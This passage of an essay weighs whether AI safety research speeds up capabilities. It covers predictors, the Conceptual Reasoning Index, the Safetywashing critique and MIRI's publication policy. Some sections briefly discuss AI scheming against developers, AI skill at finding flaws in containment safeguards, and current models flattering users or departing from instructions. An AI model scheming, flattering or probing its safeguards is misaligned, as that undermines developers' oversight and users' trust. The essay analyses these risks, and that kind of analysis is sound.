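Even if B averages 10 per cent, a few projects could have enormous effects. Critics usually cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, but another example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. In December 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed a new type of language model partly by testing it on small tasks that interpretability researchers had used to study existing models. In early 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, responded to this sort of worry by saying he couldn't name a leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability. But a design can take years to reach leading models.

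Christiano argued that most clever ideas matter little for capabilities, whoever has them, because developers have gained far more by spending money on larger models. He thought that if safety-minded people sped up AI, they did so almost entirely by pushing this strategy earlier than others would have, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But those people were trying to advance capabilities, so he didn't count their work as a by-product of safety research.

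That exclusion matters a lot because the safety community helped create the leading companies. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky helped start. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, another funder of safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

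A participant in a later discussion argued that any estimate that omits this will be badly wrong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have produced a huge share of the past decade's progress. If the community's help brought AI forward by three months and C was 2, a plausible value for the earlier years, the harm would cancel out six months of work by the entire safety field, or two and a half years if C was 10.

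Another participant accepted much of this history but doubted that it would repeat. Few machine learning researchers took AGI seriously in 2010, so those who did had an unusually large influence. Now the companies employ many such people, and one more makes little difference. The first participant replied that most researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become respectable, and that people who think for themselves about where AI is going still find the next direction first. The participant gave the example of Anthropic, which took self-improving AI more seriously than its rivals and caught up with them from far behind.

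Defenders of programmes that train safety researchers sometimes compare the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers instead of measuring the speed-up. In one invented example, a programme adds 500 people to each side of a field with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But Christiano guessed that adding 10 per cent more capabilities researchers speeds up progress by only about 3 per cent, because they get in one another's way and share the same chips. At that rate, the extra 500 would speed up capabilities by 1.5 per cent. If C is 10, this does as much harm as a 15 per cent increase in safety progress does good. If crowding is equally bad on the safety side, the 500 extra safety researchers, a 50 per cent increase, would speed up safety progress by 15 per cent, and the programme would have no net benefit.

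Aiming for a good ratio of safety to capabilities can also lead researchers to do too little. Christiano preferred a project that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities to a project that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities. The first has a worse ratio but is better as long as the nine extra units of safety do more good than the one unit of capabilities does harm.

### Applying the estimate to predictive models

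B differs greatly between training stronger predictors, studying how to use them and publicising what they can do. The table uses invented values to show how the estimate works, with A at 5 per cent and C at 10. The last column compares the harm with the good that an average safety project of the same size would do.

| Project | B | Harm as a share of that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether an existing predictor treats text from the future as fiction | 2% | 1% |
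| Training a predictor well behind the frontier, with known methods and in private | 5% | 2.5% |
| Publishing prompts that get better research out of existing predictors | 50% | 25% |
| Demonstrating a surprising new ability of a frontier predictor | 3 | 150% |
| Training a stronger predictor than anybody else has | 10 | 500% |

With these numbers, a group that trains the strongest predictor in the world would have to do five times as much for safety, per person, as the average safety researcher. A publicity campaign might do more harm than the table's estimate if it set off a rush of investment, or far less if everybody already expected the result.

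B should be highest for training stronger predictors. Christiano discounts B for safety research because it helps capabilities only by accident. That discount doesn't apply to people who set out to lower the loss, so their B starts at about 1. It rises from there because a better predictor improves many abilities at once and gives later reinforcement learning a better starting point. A frontier team also uses far more computing power than the average researcher, and its success shows rivals what is possible.

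Counting people works badly for projects that depend so much on chips, so it's simpler to start from the counterfactual acceleration. Suppose a rival would have finished an equivalent predictor two weeks later. If C is 10, the work has to contribute as much to safety as the whole safety field would in 20 weeks. If the rival were three months behind, the figure would be two and a half years.

Christiano, who was otherwise not very worried about externalities, was much more sympathetic to the objection here. He thought safety researchers should generally not build bigger models sooner just to study their problems sooner, and he found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for doing so unpersuasive. Much of the apparent value comes from being the first to make easy discoveries, which researchers could make later, once the models exist anyway. Until then, they could do the work that suits current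 models and design experiments that detect problems faster.

*When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that a safety-minded person can reasonably advance one type of AI if it is safer than the type that would otherwise come first. This case for training stronger predictors doesn't depend on studying them. Suppose the first AGI is equally likely to be a predictor, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, or another kind of system, with a 40 per cent risk. The overall risk is 25 per cent. Raising the predictor's chance of coming first from 50 to 60 per cent lowers the overall risk to 22 per cent. If each year of acceleration adds two percentage points to the risk, the change is worthwhile as long as it brings AGI forward by less than 18 months.

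This argument is weakest where it assumes that one more group can change which type of AI comes first. Many companies already want language models to succeed, so extra work on them may do little except make them succeed sooner. Someone who thinks pure predictors are safer would also have to persuade developers to stop turning them into agents, and making the predictors more accurate doesn't do that.

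### Speeding up only the useful skills

A safety researcher could avoid much of this problem by improving only the skills that safety research needs. Over the past year, the debate has centred on conceptual reasoning, or reasoning about questions that experiments and proofs can't settle, such as what goals an AI should have and whether an argument about its future behaviour is sound.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe the hope that once AI can do risk-reducing work as well as experts, it may produce far more of it than people can. Much depends on whether AI can do this work before it acquires dangerous abilities. Companies train models mostly on tasks with checkable answers, so conceptual reasoning tends to lag.

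Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have similarly argued that it may be safer to hand safety research to a weaker model with good judgement than to wait for a stronger one. In one summary of the argument, a responsible company needs 25 to 125 years' worth of conceptual work done while a reckless rival is three months from dangerous AI. The company's AI systems would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as its human staff, too fast for people to check everything. If the company could get the necessary judgement from a smaller model, it would have more time to test that model, and the model would be less able to deceive it.

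In late 2026, a critic on LessWrong called this a bad bet. The critic argued that AI systems are poor at alignment research because they handle messy concepts badly and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and that the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general. A method that fixes them for philosophy might therefore also help a system invent a new network design. The critic cited chain-of-thought prompting, which looked harmless but helped lead to reasoning models.

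The critic also accused the plan's supporters of contradicting themselves. They say outsiders can easily improve these skills because the companies have neglected them. But when someone raises the danger of speeding up AI, they reply that the companies have already spent so much that outsiders can hardly make a difference. The critic argued that if the skills overlap with general capability, the two claims can't both be true, and the work will either succeed and speed up AI or fail and waste everyone's time.

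A researcher who had helped build a dataset for decision theory, the study of rational choice, replied by comparing philosophy to Ainu, a language with very few speakers. An Ainu speaker could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it better at ethical debate in general, because the model already debates ethics in English. Similarly, the researcher had seen older Claude models make absurd errors in simple arithmetic when answering questions about decision theory, errors they didn't seem to make elsewhere. A few examples might teach a model to use the mathematics it already knows in this unfamiliar setting, without teaching it any new mathematics.

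The researcher added that when they offered philosophy datasets to people working on capabilities, those people often said the tasks were too far from their products to help much. This evidence is informal, but it comes from people with a reason to take anything useful.

Supporters claim that improving AI at a neglected skill can be both easy and nearly harmless. Both claims can be true, even if the skill overlaps with AI research, when companies have put far less effort into it. Suppose they have put 1,000 units of effort into making AI better at AI research and one unit into making it better at philosophy. An outside team that adds one unit to philosophy doubles the effort there. If a tenth of the team's work carries over to AI research, it adds 0.1 units to that effort, or 0.01 per cent.

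The calculation changes if the team discovers a new training technique. A company could apply the technique to all its work on AI research, and if this made the work 1 per cent more productive, the gain would be ten units instead of 0.1. The researcher largely accepted this argument and agreed that techniques usually carry over. They preferred narrower projects, such as recording philosophers' discussions as training data. They also expected companies, or future models, to find the general techniques without help.

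The critic also objected that nobody can rely on an AI's alignment research without good reason to think the AI is honest, and that current systems still flatter users and depart from their instructions. The critic therefore expected a lack of honesty to limit the plan more than a lack of skill, and preferred to work on honesty directly. The researcher answered that current models are aligned well enough to be useful, and noted that Claude Opus 5.5 helps with alignment experiments much more than Opus 4.1 did. But the plan depends on AI judgement in areas where researchers can't check it, as they can with experiments.

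Neither side offered a controlled test. The critic wanted examples of a method that improved a narrow skill in a language model and had no wider use. A team could train one copy of a model on philosophy and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, then compare how well they do philosophy and AI research. If only the philosophy scores differed, the critic's main worry would be much weaker.

### Whether better reasoning makes AI more dangerous

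Some opponents worry less about timelines than about scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned and are safe largely because they reason poorly about their own goals. Better conceptual reasoning might let a system notice that its goals conflict with its developers' goals and start scheming.

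The supporters williawa quotes agree that this is "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but they expect the gain for safety to be larger. They are probably right only if companies stop training once a model reasons well enough, because better conceptual reasoning then lets them stop at a smaller and less dangerous model. A company that trains until a fixed date regardless gets an equally large model that is also better at scheming.

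The researcher who answered the LessWrong critic had a related worry, that the neglect that makes a project valuable can also make it dangerous. Companies already work hard to improve AI's general skills, so outsiders add little there. But outsiders could have a large effect on skills that would help an AI take over and that no company is trying to improve, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that developers use to contain it.

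Researchers working on the safety of predictors have a similar choice of targets. They can lower the loss, which improves the whole model and benefits everyone who uses it. Or they can improve conditional forecasting, a much narrower skill at which AI systems have been unusually bad. Training data that teach a model to separate a law's effects from the reasons for passing it might help governments a great deal while adding little to the model's ability to do AI research. Such training would still help some agents, though.

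### Benchmarks that confuse safety with capability

To tell whether a project has improved safety more than capabilities, researchers have to measure the two separately. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, showed how often researchers had failed to do this. The team tested dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score across the models.

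Scores on several safety benchmarks rose closely with models' general capability, including scores on tests of common moral judgements and of avoiding popular misconceptions. A developer could raise its scores on these tests just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. On other benchmarks, more capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attempts to make them misbehave, and they had more knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

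A forecasting score can easily mix honesty about uncertainty with knowledge. Suppose half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes. One model gives every question a 50 per cent chance of yes. Another picks the right answer nine times in ten and always says it is 90 per cent sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches how often they are right, but their average squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09 respectively. Anyone using squared error to test honesty about uncertainty would therefore mostly be measuring knowledge.

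Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, had earlier divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. He counted accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals. Christiano objected that companies lose business when their models confidently state falsehoods, so anyone who fixes this makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value isn't the same as general capability. An honest model may sell better without being better at research, though the extra sales could attract investment.

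*Safetywashing* recommends that safety researchers concentrate on goals they can separate from general capability. This criterion helps in choosing projects, but it doesn't define safety well. A safety property and general capability can rise together across models because larger models are better at both, even if somebody could improve one without the other. A benchmark can also be independent of capability because it measures nothing important. And the relationship can change over time. Hendrycks has said that if making image classifiers harder to fool ever became the best way to make them more accurate, capabilities researchers would quickly take up the problem and safety researchers should move on to others.

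The Conceptual Reasoning Index, published in August 2026, is a harder case because it measures a capability on purpose. Its largest part tests how well a model judges arguments about philosophy and AI risk. The dataset contains 1,461 arguments, almost all rated by one of the researchers, Emery Cooper. The second part checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. The third has 407 questions about decision theory. Cooper and colleagues combine them as follows:

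index = 0.6 × judging arguments + 0.2 × consistency + 0.2 × decision theory

Experts disagree, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on the first part. This puts the highest realistic index score at about 0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so much of the improvement came without special effort by safety researchers.

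However, the index ranks some models differently than general benchmarks do. Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many outside benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on the index, and Google and Meta's best general models also scored below other models from the same companies. A team that wanted to show it had improved conceptual reasoning in particular could first work out how much the index usually rises with general capability. If a ten-point gain in general capability normally brings four points on the index, and a new model with that gain rises seven, the extra three points would suggest a specific improvement in conceptual reasoning.

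A group working on predictors would need the same kind of correction. Better forecasts of inflation or elections would mostly show that the group's model was more capable. The group would learn more about safety by testing whether the model's forecasts fit the situation in the prompt, indicate when the model can't determine what happened, and stay the same whether or not they will be published. It should compare models with similar losses, since a stronger predictor might pass more of these tests without being safer to rely on.

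### Deciding what to publish

Publishing a useful result can advance both AI safety and AI capabilities. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most new research private unless it specifically decided to release it. Soares, then its director, explained that some of MIRI's ideas might help people build more capable AI. He also thought that researchers who expected to publish everything might avoid dangerous lines of thought, even when those led somewhere important.

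Critics objected that secrecy excludes the people most likely to find mistakes. Outside researchers couldn't build on MIRI's work, and donors found it hard to judge whether the work deserved their money. At the end of 2020, MIRI said that the research it had begun under this policy had largely failed. We can't tell whether the research would have succeeded if MIRI had done it openly. Keeping the failures private avoided helping competitors, but it also meant that outsiders could learn little from them and may have repeated some.

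MIRI's policy was stricter than most, but the reasoning behind it remains common. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* notes that most research is useful for both safety and capabilities, and that safety researchers have often concluded they should keep it secret or release it carefully. It also describes a reason to share some of it. If disaster is more likely to come from AI that produces plausible but wrong safety research than from AI that schemes, both safety researchers and AI companies would benefit from more reliable systems.

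Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, disputes the common assumption that AI companies have already thought of anything people might say about capabilities in public. Some questions have so many parts and connections to other fields that even experts who have worked on them for years can miss a promising approach, so an outsider could contribute something new without realising it. This makes the assumption unsafe as a general rule, though it doesn't show how often outsiders have such ideas.

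Christiano objected to publicity more than to research. He praised Anthropic for using an early chatbot in its research without generating excitement about it, even though a demonstration would have helped it raise money. A group taking that approach could share its findings about a predictor's failures without publicly demonstrating the predictor's best abilities. It could also give a sensitive result to a few safety teams first, as software security researchers do when they find a flaw. The result could still leak, and the teams that most need it may work for the companies whose progress worries the group.

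The group should settle these rules before it has exciting results to announce. The LessWrong critic similarly asked dual-use researchers to commit in advance to a policy for dangerous findings and to invite others to criticize their plans.

### Questions to ask before starting

People can bend this kind of reasoning to suit themselves. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, Soares's 2022 post about serial research, pointed out that most of the promised benefits to alignment haven't happened yet. Almost any conclusion is therefore possible, and researchers will want to conclude that their own work is good. Written answers to specific questions would at least let somebody else check the reasoning. For a team that wants to teach a model conditional forecasting, they might be:

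1. Who would use the forecasts to lower the risk, and how would they act differently? If no government or laboratory has agreed to try them, the team should count the benefit as uncertain.
2. Can the team use a predictor that people can already buy? If it needs a stronger one, it should ask what it would lose by waiting for somebody else to release it.
3. Will it produce training data for one skill or a technique that works for many? A technique needs much more caution, even if the team only ever uses it for forecasting.
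4. When would somebody else have done the same work? The answer reduces the benefit as well as the harm, since a result that was coming next month anyway adds only a month of safety.
5. Which other abilities might improve? The team could choose tests of AI research and long-term planning before training begins, and run them on a copy of the model trained without the new data.
6. What could a misaligned agent do with better forecasts of its own actions? This may matter more than any effect on timelines.
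7. Who will see the results, and who can decide to withhold them? At least one of those people should have nothing to gain from publication.
8. What values of A, B and C would make the project a mistake? The team could ask a critic to choose the values independently, and should be ready to drop the project if the critic's values are as plausible as its own.
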